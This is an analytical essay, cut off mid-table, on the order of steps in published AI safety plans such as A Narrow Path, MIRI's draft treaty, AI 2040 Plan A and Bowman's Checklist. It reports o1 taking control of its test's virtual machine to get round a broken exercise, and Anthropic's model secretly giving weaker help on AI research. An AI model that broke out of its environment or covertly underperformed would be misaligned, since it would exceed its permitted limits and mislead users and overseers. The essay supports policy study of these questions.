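# The order of steps in published AI safety plans: what each plan says must come first, and why

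## What does it mean to say that one step of an AI safety plan depends on another?

An AI safety plan sets out what companies, governments or both should do to prevent much more capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Most published plans concern one or both of two levels of capability. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, including by doing much of AI research itself. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of the plans respond to the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody yet has a trusted method for doing this with a system smarter than the people who check it.

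Several plans divide the way to these thresholds into phases, each with its own goals and each meant to end before the next begins. Dividing a plan this way means making claims about order, such as that a ban has to precede a treaty or that safeguards have to precede a more capable model. A dependency claim is a statement that step B cannot, should not or will not happen before step A, which is called the prerequisite. Planners lose years if they include an unnecessary wait, and somebody may build a dangerous system too early if they leave out a necessary one.

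### The plans and their phases

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, published the Checklist, his personal list of what a developer must get done. A month later, ControlAI, a nonprofit that works against catastrophic risks from AI, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers. Developers also write rules for themselves, which require tests and safeguards for each more capable model.

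Other plans are written for states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier treaty proposals and recommended a conditional treaty. The newest plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, a year-by-year scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

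| Plan | Author and date | Who should act | Phases in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | ControlAI, October 2024 | Governments | Prevent ASI for 20 years; build stable international oversight; develop TAI under human control |
| The Checklist | Sam Bowman, September 2024 | A leading AI developer | Prepare; use TAI to help with safety research; hand the largest decisions to legitimate institutions |
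| Developers' own rules | Anthropic and others, from 2023 | Each developer | Test a model; match safeguards to its risks; deploy it or train a stronger one |
| Draft international agreement | MIRI, November 2025 | The US and China, then other states | Joint pledge and domestic tracking of chips; regular disclosure; tested limits on training; binding agreement |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | States and their AI safety institutes | Assess the risks; pause if they become unacceptable |
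| AI 2040: Plan A | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The US and China, with the AI companies | Agree and count chips; pause training; advance under supervision to the level of top human experts; hold there for alignment research; hand over to aligned AI; build ASI |

The planners use phases for different reasons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's director said he ordered his phases by the most pressing danger at each point. He argued that superintelligence built now would probably kill everyone, so preventing it comes first. Rivalry between states and companies would then weaken these preventive measures, so an international system comes next. People would have time to develop transformative AI as a tool only after that system is in place.

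MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes a staged path to the full agreement because MIRI's researchers do not expect states to adopt it "from a standing start". Bowman groups his goals by how capable the strongest models have become, but he takes the goals more seriously than the grouping.

The AI Futures Project worked through the steps to avoid abstractions such as doom and utopia. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. This is a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't support any particular order of steps, which needs a separate argument.

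### Four kinds of dependency

A feasibility dependency holds when nobody can do step B at all without step A. Inspectors cannot audit a data centre that they do not know exists, so finding the chips has to precede auditing them. But the search does not have to be complete before audits begin. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, the US and China are expected to trace about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips under the plan. Auditors need most of the chips to be found, but they could start on each site as soon as somebody found it, even while the remaining 1.5 per cent stayed hidden.

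In a safety dependency, doing B without A is possible but dangerous. For example, a company can release a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons before it has built any safeguards against that use. People often state such dependencies as if B were impossible without A. Miotti says that until we know how to control superintelligence, "we just cannot afford to develop" it, but he is worried because companies might be able to develop it before then. Unlike a feasibility dependency, a safety dependency holds only if some person, company or state enforces it.

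A political dependency exists when the people or states needed for step B will not agree to it without step A. In the Plan A scenario, the American government will not restrain its own companies while it expects China to carry on and take the lead, so a joint deal has to come first. Such claims are about what particular people will accept, which can change. MIRI says of its own proposal that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after an alarming near miss or a surge of public support.

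Another kind is the evidence dependency, where nobody can tell whether B is right, or has succeeded, without what A reveals. A legal limit on the size of training runs is an example. Regulators can measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, but they want to limit what the finished model can do. Miotti points out that no science of measuring intelligence connects the two, and that better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A parliament could still pass a limit without that science, but it would not know whether the number was right.

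MIRI's draft sets limits on AI training first instead of waiting for the science. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, requires monitoring above 10^22, and lets a technical body test new models and move the thresholds as it learns. This order works when an early error is easy to reverse, and here it probably is, because the starting limit is strict. By MIRI's figures, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times the prohibited amount of compute by 2025.

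A single sentence can contain more than one kind of claim. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says in its preamble that the treaty's stability relies on the ability to verify that parties are complying. This could be a political claim that states will leave a treaty if they can't check on each other. It could also be a safety claim that states will stay in and some will secretly cheat. Diplomatic history can help assess the political claim, while assessing the safety claim requires estimating how much a state could achieve by cheating before anyone noticed.

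Planners also blur the distinctions between "necessary", "helpful" and "sufficient". Step A is necessary for B if B fails without it. It is merely helpful if it makes B cheaper, faster or more likely, and sufficient if it brings about B on its own. Suppose one company learned how to control superintelligence. That might be necessary for a safe outcome, but Miotti observes that it would not be sufficient, because the company could not make its competitors, or a company in another country, use the method.

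*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports Larsen's conclusion that building more data centres during a US–China deal is a good idea if and only if three conditions hold: fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and both sides can count on the chips being destroyed if the deal collapses. Each condition is necessary, and the three together are sufficient. A reader who doubts the verification can therefore reject the building programme without disputing the benefits.

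### Strict sequence, overlap and the cost of waiting

Even if step B really depends on step A, B may not have to wait until A is finished. Sometimes B can start when A is half done, and sometimes the two can run side by side as long as B does not finish first. For example, research on how to align ASI can go on today, years before anyone could build one, because the safety dependency applies to building ASI.

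*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but argues that serious work on making AI systems safe is worth doing at the same time, even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult. It disagrees with some advocates who would put nearly all their effort into slowing AI down and leave technical safety work aside. Steps also overlap in MIRI's path, where research on verification begins in the earliest stage, alongside the diplomacy that will later need the results.

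Whether steps depend on each other affects how long a plan takes. Suppose a register of AI chips takes 2 years to compile, a treaty takes 3 years to negotiate, and a programme of alignment research takes 4 years. If each task must wait for the one before it, the plan takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 years. If none must wait, and there are enough people to do all three at once, it takes 4 years, the length of the longest task. A planner who puts the tasks in sequence without a reason may therefore add five years unnecessarily.

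Usually only some of the waits are necessary. If the treaty needs the register but the research needs neither, the plan takes 5 years, because the register and treaty take that long and the research finishes within that time. If the research has to wait for the treaty but the register can proceed alongside, the plan takes 7 years. So how much a critic shortens the plan depends on which dependency they remove.

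Five years is a long time by the planners' own estimates. Alexander thinks a US–China deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because arms treaties tend to lapse and a secret project gets further with its hidden chips the longer the deal runs. Cheating also gets easier as technology becomes cheaper and better.

Ignoring a real dependency can do more harm than waiting, depending on the kind of dependency. If the negotiators start at once and find after two years that the finished register changes the terms, they have to begin again. They still sign in year five, as they would have if they had waited, so they have wasted only effort. But a developer that trains a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready may not get a second attempt.

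Overlap can also create a danger that neither step has alone. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, progress in AI software pauses from about 2030 while compute, the stock of specialised chips and the calculations done on them, keeps growing, by roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. The extra compute could help safety research. But if the deal broke down, developers could restart software progress with vastly more chips, and AI systems that improve AI systems would advance far faster than without the pause. Anyone planning to overlap two steps therefore has to consider what happens if one of them stops halfway.

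### Dates, triggers and exit criteria

A phase can end on a date or when somebody judges that a condition holds. An exit criterion is the test for whether a phase is over. A trigger is an observed event or capability level, rather than a date, that starts a step. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes a trigger. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announces the treaty paper, the Existential Risk Observatory proposes that AI development should pause when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable. The proposal sets no year for the pause, and the trigger might never occur.

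A Narrow Path calls for no superintelligence for at least 20 years. When the interviewer asked why 20, Miotti called the number "a forcing function". Planners with a 20-year target have to ask whether their measures would hold for that long, whereas a vaguer aim would let them settle for measures that help a little. He also said that the work might take less time, and he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that in principle the wait should last until the problem is solved. The 20 years are therefore a substitute for that criterion, which nobody can yet define precisely.

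The year in Plan A's title is a forecast rather than a deadline. Alexander explains that people hand authority to AI systems once they are very certain that those systems are aligned, which the authors guess could be around 2040. He adds that if the AI systems then say they need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, they should have until 2100. MIRI's draft likewise postpones ASI until adequate protections exist. It sets no end date but schedules a review conference every three years.

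A fixed date for ending a phase is easy to check, but it can be wrong. Twenty years may pass with alignment still unsolved, and a government that has promised its companies an end to the ban will be under pressure to keep the promise. Criteria avoid this problem, but people will argue over who judges them and how, since a phrase like "very certain" doesn't specify a measurement. A trigger set at some level of capability has its own evidence dependency, because somebody must be able to measure the capability before the trigger can work. For most of these plans, it seems sensible to end the phase when a criterion is met and to set fixed dates on which people must report how far they are from meeting it.

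### Four checks on a dependency claim

The same four checks apply to every claimed dependency in the plans.

1. Do the authors name a mechanism? They should be able to say what goes wrong if B comes first. "Governance has to catch up" names nothing that could go wrong. "If America slows down alone, China takes the lead" does, and a critic can examine it.
2. Is there a substitute for the prerequisite? Plan A lets researchers use expert-level AI systems before anyone knows that they are aligned, because guarded data centres and constant monitoring take the place of trust.
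3. Has the later step ever happened without the earlier one, in AI or in a comparable field? One clear case refutes a "cannot". It does much less against a "should not", since people sometimes take a bad risk and get away with it.
4. What observation would refute the claim? The Plan A authors give a good answer. As *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them, readers should prefer a complete halt first, which they call Plan S, insofar as they think that a deal would be stable and that more capable AI early on would help little with safety or bring dangers greater than its help.

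MIRI's staged path illustrates the checks. The claim is roughly that the US and China will make small commitments and open channels of communication before they sign a binding limit on AI training. The mechanism, which is mostly implicit, is that officials get used to exchanging information and both sides learn from joint tests which verification methods work. These early steps have a substitute, since MIRI thinks a crisis could bring rapid action.

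At least one treaty on MIRI's list of precedents was reached without years of smaller commitments on the same weapons first. The Washington naval conference opened in November 1921 with a surprise American proposal to scrap warships, and five powers signed binding limits the following February. Battleships are much harder to hide than chips, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, it suggests that small commitments are helpful but not necessary, which fits MIRI's description of the path as one way states might reach a binding limit. A binding US–China limit on training that arrived without the earlier stages would refute the claim that those stages must come first.

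## Why does A Narrow Path put a ban first, international institutions second and science third?

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and set up regulators that should "prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions to keep those laws in force. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build transformative AI that people can control.

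The numbering in A Narrow Path implies that the institutions depend on the ban and that the science depends on the institutions. Both claims are weaker than they look, and some of the best evidence against them comes from ControlAI's own proposals.

### What each phase contains

| Phase | Conditions | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | No AIs that improve other AIs; none that can break out of their environment; none that are unbounded; none that are superhuman at general tasks | Legal prohibitions; licences for developers and data centres; proof of safety before deployment; a treaty on common limits |
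| 1: Stability | Dangerous AI does not spread; an international structure exists; countries can check on each other; members benefit from joining | International monitoring of chips and of national licensing; sanctions for breaches; a joint laboratory that shares its results |
| 2: Flourishing | People can predict what an AI system will and won't do before they build it | Research on measuring intelligence; engineering methods that make AI systems safe by design |

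In his Future of Life Institute interview, ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, used o1, an OpenAI model from September 2024, to illustrate the Phase 0 condition about AIs breaking out. Testers gave o1 a faulty hacking exercise. The model got control of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that instead. It got past one of the barriers around it but never left OpenAI's server.

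An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot say in advance what it will be unable to do. A program that looks for cancer in medical images is bounded, because it has learned nothing else and has no means of running code. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is bounded too, although it is superhuman at its one task. Miotti thinks developers could also bound a general system. For instance, if they could show that a chatbot's training data contained no chemistry and that the chatbot had not learned any indirectly, a regulator could accept that it won't help anyone make a chemical weapon.

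ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief that campaigners can take to lawmakers in any country, turns the conditions into a proposal for national law. An independent regulator, which could grow out of the country's AI safety institute, would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

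The four prohibitions would apply to models of every size. A regulator could take away an offender's licences, delete the AI system and pursue criminal charges. An AI Safety Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

The compute licence makes it harder to evade the training licence. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Miotti compares this delay to breakout time in nuclear arms control, the time a country would need to make a bomb once it decided to cheat. Ten such data centres, cooperating perfectly, could reach the threshold in under four months. He thinks training across distant sites is too inefficient for that at present, and that monitoring would have to detect any attempt.

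Phase 1 would create two international bodies. The International AI Safety Commission would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would monitor stocks of chips and check that each country enforces the safety conditions. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a shared laboratory with the security of a military programme. Its researchers could do more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to do, and GUARD would share the results with member countries once it had shown that the results were safe.

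### Does the ban have to come before the institutions?

Miotti's reason for starting with the ban is that "the first thing we need to do is to stop dying". Without a ban, if diplomats spend ten years designing an agency while companies go on training larger models, somebody may build superintelligence before the agency opens.

This is a good reason to hurry the ban but not to delay the agency, since a parliament can draft a licensing law while diplomats negotiate an inspection regime. ControlAI doesn't fully separate the two steps either, because Phase 0 already includes an international treaty on common limits. Phase 0 could hardly work without that treaty, because no country's law binds a company in another country. National laws could stop "anyone" from building superintelligence only if every country able to build it passed one.

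Phase 0 also depends on Phase 1. Miotti expects the Phase 0 measures to collapse under competition unless an international system supports them. He thinks a country might keep up a ban alone for a few years, but a 20-year ban needs Phase 1 to begin long before the 20 years end. How long any such agreement could last is also an issue for AI 2040: Plan A.

Other plans introduce limits and institutions together, or start with institutions. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a package that includes a global cap on compute and a multinational consortium called MAGIC, which would enforce the cap. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to give governments positive evidence that their experiments were safe. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out separate sequences of phases for national regulation and an international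 agency. The agency's sequence does not have to wait for a ban on superintelligence. Its first five phases are, in order, evaluating the most advanced models, joining up the national AI safety institutes, agreeing on safeguards at summits, monitoring, and trial inspections of data centres.

History has examples of both orders. States founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the main prohibition, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s is a ban that never got an inspectorate. Miotti counts it as a success because countries have rarely used such weapons, though he concedes that some have broken it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing.

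Human cloning is his third precedent, and he describes a strong, immediate ban in the United States, China and Russia. This overstates the US case, because Congress has never passed a federal ban and state laws differ. Cloning does suggest that restraint can last with very few international institutions, but governments seem to have far less to gain from cloning a person than from superintelligence.

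An early ban would probably help in building institutions because it would allow more time for negotiations, but the precedents don't show that one is necessary. If an agency were already inspecting data centres while its members still had no ban, that would refute the claim that a ban must come first.

### What red-teamers found in Phase 0

Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a policy sprint on ControlAI's proposals. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety, lists one entry that red-teamed the whole framework, searching it for failure modes and likely objections. Another participant examined how Phase 0 would fare in China and found problems at every level of government.

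ControlAI wants regulators independent enough from politicians to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators work under ministries led by the Communist Party, and officials or favoured companies can pressure them. Local governments below them gain from having a successful AI company nearby. During China's clean-air programme from 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

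Companies could also find loopholes, for example by training several models, each below the licensing threshold, and merging them after the audit. A national government might also lose interest in the treaty. While China depends on imported chips, it could lose access to them by defecting. It would have less to lose if it made its own, and the United States is already in roughly that position.

The air-pollution comparison probably makes enforcement look harder than it would be, because Hebei alone had a great many factories to watch, while few companies anywhere can train the largest models. The worry about changing national interests is more serious and bears directly on the order of the phases. ControlAI deals with defection by states mainly in Phase 1, when the Phase 0 treaty is already supposed to be in force. But governments decide whether to sign a treaty partly based on what they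 would gain and what would happen if a rival cheated. The participant therefore wanted the incentives offered from the start, including access to chips and markets, a prominent role in GUARD and a share in the benefits of safe AI.

He or she also suggested a substitute for independent regulators. IAEA inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear industry alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the Party, so competent local agencies and outside inspection may provide much of what ControlAI expects from independent regulators. This substitute also belongs to Phase 1, but it would have to exist in Phase 0 for the ban to work in China.

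### Does the science have to wait for the institutions?

Miotti says that after Phase 1, "we can look into building a flourishing future." This means learning how to measure and predict intelligence, then using that knowledge to build transformative AI. These two steps depend on the earlier phases in different ways.

Building powerful AI before there is a stable international system could be dangerous, because a country competing with others might cross into superintelligence "accidentally or willingly", as Miotti puts it. This is a plausible safety reason for the order. But instead of waiting for that system to settle, ControlAI would let GUARD, a single heavily guarded laboratory, start building transformative AI during Phase 1. The security and oversight around GUARD therefore have to come before that work, but a fully settled international order can come later.

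Some transformative AI might arrive even earlier. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates, even without superintelligence. It is unclear how this fits with the Phase 0 limit on general intelligence, because he also wants regulators to treat a system that outperforms human remote workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Perhaps many narrow systems, each limited to one kind of work, would do the automating. If so, much of what A Narrow Path promises for Phase 2 could happen in Phase 0, without a general-purpose AI worker.

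The case for delaying measurement is much weaker. ControlAI names no harm that would result if scientists learned to measure intelligence early, and Miotti says that governments should begin now, with their AI safety institutes as a natural place to do it. One could argue that a deep theory of what makes systems intelligent might also teach people how to build more intelligent ones, so publishing it while companies are racing could do harm. That would be a reason to keep some theoretical work inside a place like GUARD, but it hardly applies to a better test of what a finished model can do.

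Phase 0 needs such tests in any case. To enforce a rule against AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, a regulator needs a way to compare the two. It also needs a method for predicting what a model will do, so that it can judge a developer's argument that the model is bounded. MIRI's researchers, who want a stricter ban than ControlAI does, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Developers have scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as they add compute and data. According to Miotti, these can show roughly that a bigger model will be more capable, but not at what size it will code or persuade as well as a person.

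The ban in Phase 0 depends on knowledge that ControlAI schedules for Phase 2. Compute thresholds substitute for that knowledge, and a regulator can set them low to leave a margin for error. MIRI's draft is more cautious, prohibiting training at a tenth of the compute at which ControlAI would start to require a licence.

Any safety margin in a fixed compute threshold shrinks as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. If an advance of that size came every two years during a 20-year ban, a training run just under the threshold in the last year would achieve as much as one with about 370 million (7.2^10) times the compute in the first. Progress may well be slower, particularly if researchers have less compute for experiments,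 but a fixed threshold still wouldn't last 20 years. One reader who commented on *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from inventing better algorithms.

ControlAI answers that the AI Safety Board can change the thresholds, and that the comparison with remote workers should catch a model that uses little compute but is unusually capable. In that comparison, the regulator would give the AI and the human workers the same real jobs and see where the AI fails. Miotti prefers this to exam-style benchmarks, which developers train their models to beat and which mostly rank AI systems against each other.

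A regulator can run this test only on a model that has already been trained. MIRI says developers must stop before they train a dangerous system, so by its standard the test would come too late for the first one. The test could still work if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, because the regulator would see the results approaching human level, but it would fail if one training run produced a large jump.

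Miotti compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature. People first compared how hot and cold water felt on each hand, and only later built reliable thermometers and a theory that explained them. This history suggests a different order for the plan. Phase 0 needs crude measures of capability, with wide safety margins and regular revision, while the mature theory has no deadline. Measurement would begin in Phase 0 and continue through all three phases, and only the building of transformative AI would wait for international oversight. If regulators enforced a capability limit for years using compute thresholds alone, without being surprised by any model, that would be evidence that even crude measures of capability were unnecessary.

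### The rule against AIs improving AIs

The first condition of Phase 0 in A Narrow Path is that no AI system may improve other AI systems. ControlAI argues that the other limits in the ban can't last without this one. If AI systems can find better algorithms at machine speed, they can produce superhuman models within a compute cap that was supposed to prevent them, and no human supervisor will be able to follow what they are doing.

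The critic, who commented on the post announcing *A Narrow Path*, thought the rule wasn't worth including because it would stop few dangers that the other three conditions did not already cover, or would stop them badly. The critic also thought the rule would be too unpopular to pass, and that a version weak enough to pass would be useless. The critic preferred to keep the other three conditions and rely more on policies that react to dangers as they appear.

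ControlAI replied that it had written the rule narrowly. The rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by a person writing the rules. Programmers could still improve AI by hand, and handwritten code could still improve other handwritten code. ControlAI said that this left most harmless software alone and greatly reduced the rule's burden.

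The next question in the thread was whether "found system" also describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today. It does, and Miotti gives modern language models as his examples. So the reply addresses the fear that the rule would catch ordinary software, but not the burden on AI companies, whose engineers use language models to write their code. In the interview, Miotti narrowed the rule further. A clear violation would be GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. The rule would allow using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips. Courts would settle the cases in between.

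The brief for lawmakers words the ban more loosely. It would forbid one AI system to build or upgrade another, "particularly those not directly written by humans", and "particularly" could be read as extending the ban beyond found systems. A legislator who wanted the narrower ban would have to use the original definition.

The rule would disrupt AI companies more now than when ControlAI proposed it. Miotti acknowledged in the interview that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their own models to speed up their engineers, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes frontier companies increasingly automating their own development. This trend gives ControlAI a reason to act early that doesn't depend on extinction coming next year. The longer companies rely on AI systems to do research, the more they will lose if a government bans the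 practice, and the harder they will fight the law.

A small episode at Anthropic gives some idea of the resistance. The company announced that its model Fable 5 would give less effective help with certain AI research without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that secretly gave worse answers about designing AI chips, and he reported that Anthropic backed down after a widespread outcry. This is weak evidence of how people would react to a public law, because Willison objected largely to the secrecy and a regulator's rule would be open. Anthropic's restriction on chip design also went further than ControlAI's would.

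A different objection is that the danger is smaller than people think. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, for much the same reasons that humans do. If so, regulators should spend more effort on other risks. But ControlAI's rule mostly concerns the choices of companies, and even if Salib is right, an engineer could tell a model to improve the next one whether or not it would choose to. His argument would undermine the rule only if an AI's reluctance led it to refuse the work or do it badly, and developers could not train the reluctance away.

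The critic's better point is that the rule may be redundant. If thresholds, safety cases and tests against human workers were enough to keep AI below superhuman level, the rule would add a burden and little safety. But thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, and automated research would speed up that decline. A ban of two or three years might work without the rule. For a 20-year ban, the rule looks close to necessary, though even perfect enforcement would leave human researchers free to find the same algorithms more slowly.

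### Can one country act before there is a treaty?

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is a campaign to get the Phase 0 measures into law. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone who matters in a democracy, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI accepts that only international rules can prevent superintelligence, but says countries must lead by "implementing these measures domestically first" so that they can then build enough agreement and pressure for a treaty.

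International institutions depend on the ban politically, apparently because a country with its own law is more credible when it asks others for one, and has shown them that the law can work. The argument against this order is that no state will restrain itself while its rivals race ahead. Miotti describes this problem himself when he argues for Phase 1, saying that a government that has limited its own AI companies sees other countries rushing past and wonders, "Why am I limiting myself?" Plan A starts with a joint deal because of the same worry.

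ControlAI's evidence for its order is a campaign in Britain. In less than three months, over 20 members of Parliament from several parties publicly supported the campaign, more than one in three of those ControlAI had briefed. That means it had briefed perhaps 60 people, out of well over a thousand in the two houses, and it may have started with the most sympathetic. The result does show that politicians will endorse binding rules before a treaty exists, but endorsing them is much easier than voting to hold back a British company while its American competitors carry on.

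Governments' actions since 2023 support each side in part. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 governments agreed that they should act on severe risks from AI. Most of them had no law on the subject yet, and the promises they obtained from companies were voluntary. A non-binding international agreement can evidently come before national laws.

AI safety institutes spread in the order ControlAI proposes, with domestic action first. Britain and the United States opened theirs, and at the next summit, in 2024, other governments committed to building their own. The same year, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of leading scientists from China and Western countries called for an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and eventually help audit regulation across borders. Such a body needs national authorities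 to bring together, so domestic action has to come first here. But a country gives up nothing by opening an institute that tests models with the companies' consent. ControlAI says the British government has promised to make its institute a statutory body, but Parliament would still have to give it the power to stop a training run.

The European Union has gone further than that. Its AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, without waiting for the United States or China. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies the European Commission as the only enforcer of these rules and finds gaps in them. The duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition written for AI systems in use, so it can leave out an incident at a developer that causes no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines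 that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

The Act is a counterexample to the broad claim that no government will bind AI developers while others race. It is weaker evidence about a ban, because it sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Europe also has fewer leading AI companies to hold back than the United States or China. The law and its enforcer are shared by 27 countries, so it is as much an example of an international agreement as of a country acting alone.

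Australia moved the other way in December 2025, when its government dropped ten planned mandatory guardrails that would have required AI developers to manage risks, test their systems and submit to outside assessment. Johnson (2025) reported that business had got what it wanted. The government also scrapped a proposed advisory body of experts, according to ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, though it kept plans for an AI safety institute. The guardrails were far milder than ControlAI's prohibitions, and the government dropped them even though Australia had no leading developer to protect. Other governments in the region were passing AI laws at the time, so the lack of a treaty can't fully explain the decision. Pressure from domestic business was enough to stop the guardrails, and a treaty would have had to overcome that pressure too.

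Biological weapons are an older and closer case, because a great power restrained itself first and a treaty followed. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union still had one, and the international convention came in 1972. But Nixon gave up little, because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological ones were of much military use. American leaders who see AI as the main source of future power would give up much more by restraining themselves first.

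The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that countries will act alone when they have little to lose. They will open institutes, require reports or license models that their companies would have tested anyway. They are much less likely to accept a limit alone if it requires a large sacrifice, and the countries where a limit on the most capable models would matter most also have the most to lose from it. ControlAI may be right that every country that acts makes a global restriction more likely, but twenty laws in countries without frontier developers would restrain AI development less than one law in the United States.

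A government could also avoid choosing between the two orders. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which each state prohibits training above a threshold under its own law, monitors its own chips and lets foreign inspectors check, so that rivals know it is complying. States then carry out the treaty through national law. A parliament could prepare for this by passing a limit now that takes effect only when named rivals adopt an equivalent one. The country would have a regulator, trained staff and a tested licensing system by the time negotiations finished, and its companies would have lost nothing in the meantime. Whether inspection has to work before anyone signs is a separate verification problem.

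The case for ControlAI's order would be much stronger if the United States or China adopted a binding limit on its own most capable models, kept it for several years while the other raced, and then obtained a treaty. If the two countries instead agreed on limits first and wrote their domestic laws afterwards, countries would not have needed to lead by example.

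## What does Sam Bowman's Checklist say must be done before AI systems take over safety research?

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out 25 goals for Anthropic or a developer in a similar position. Bowman wrote it for a company that expects to build transformative AI within a few years, in a political climate much like that of 2024, whereas ControlAI would have governments postpone transformative AI until an international system can contain it. He says most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of his major points.

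Bowman defines transformative AI (TAI) more strictly than most planners do, as AI that could replace a human in any remote job, including AI research. He thinks that if such AI is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, and that substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. Safety researchers would have only that interval to use human-level AI on the problems of superhuman AI, so much of the list is preparation for it.

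### Twenty-five items in three chapters

Chapter 1, "Preparation", covers the time before transformative AI (TAI). In Chapter 2, which Bowman calls "making the AI systems do our homework", the best models are roughly as capable as people and speed up research on both capabilities and safety. People can still follow most of what the models do. In Chapter 3, "Life after TAI", the models are broadly superhuman, and people struggle to keep up with them or understand their strategies.

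Bowman says or clearly implies that 13 of the 25 items are each needed for some later step. Several concern safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| Chapter | Item | What has to wait for it | Argument for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay near the frontier of capabilities | Useful safety research | Researchers need the most advanced models |
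| 1 | Largely solve alignment training for early TAI | Using AI as a researcher | An unreliable AI researcher could do harm |
| 1 | Make early TAI reliably harmless | Deploying early TAI | Alignment training will leave some faults |
| 1 | Prepare safety cases | Approving near-human-level models | Nobody can specify the right tests far ahead |
| 1 | Gather evidence of robustness | High-stakes deployment | Safeguards must also work on rare inputs |
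| 1 | Develop other science for safety cases | Strong safety cases | Interpretability alone will probably not be enough |
| 1 | Protect model weights | Deploying dangerous models | A thief could disable the safeguards |
| 1 | Build tests for the next safety level | Reaching that level | Good tests take many attempts |
| 1 | Find trusted judges of safety cases | Deploying new frontier models | Outsiders need a verdict they can trust |
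| 1 | Prepare to pause or withdraw models | Relying on the company's safety rules | An unplanned pause could ruin the company |
| 1 | Lay the groundwork on AI welfare | A sound welfare policy in Chapter 2 | A late, rushed policy would probably be incoherent |
| 2 | Protect weights from the most capable states | Working safely with valuable TAI | States will badly want to steal it |
| 2 | Learn to align substantially superhuman AI | Chapter 3 | A misaligned one could quickly defeat other safeguards |

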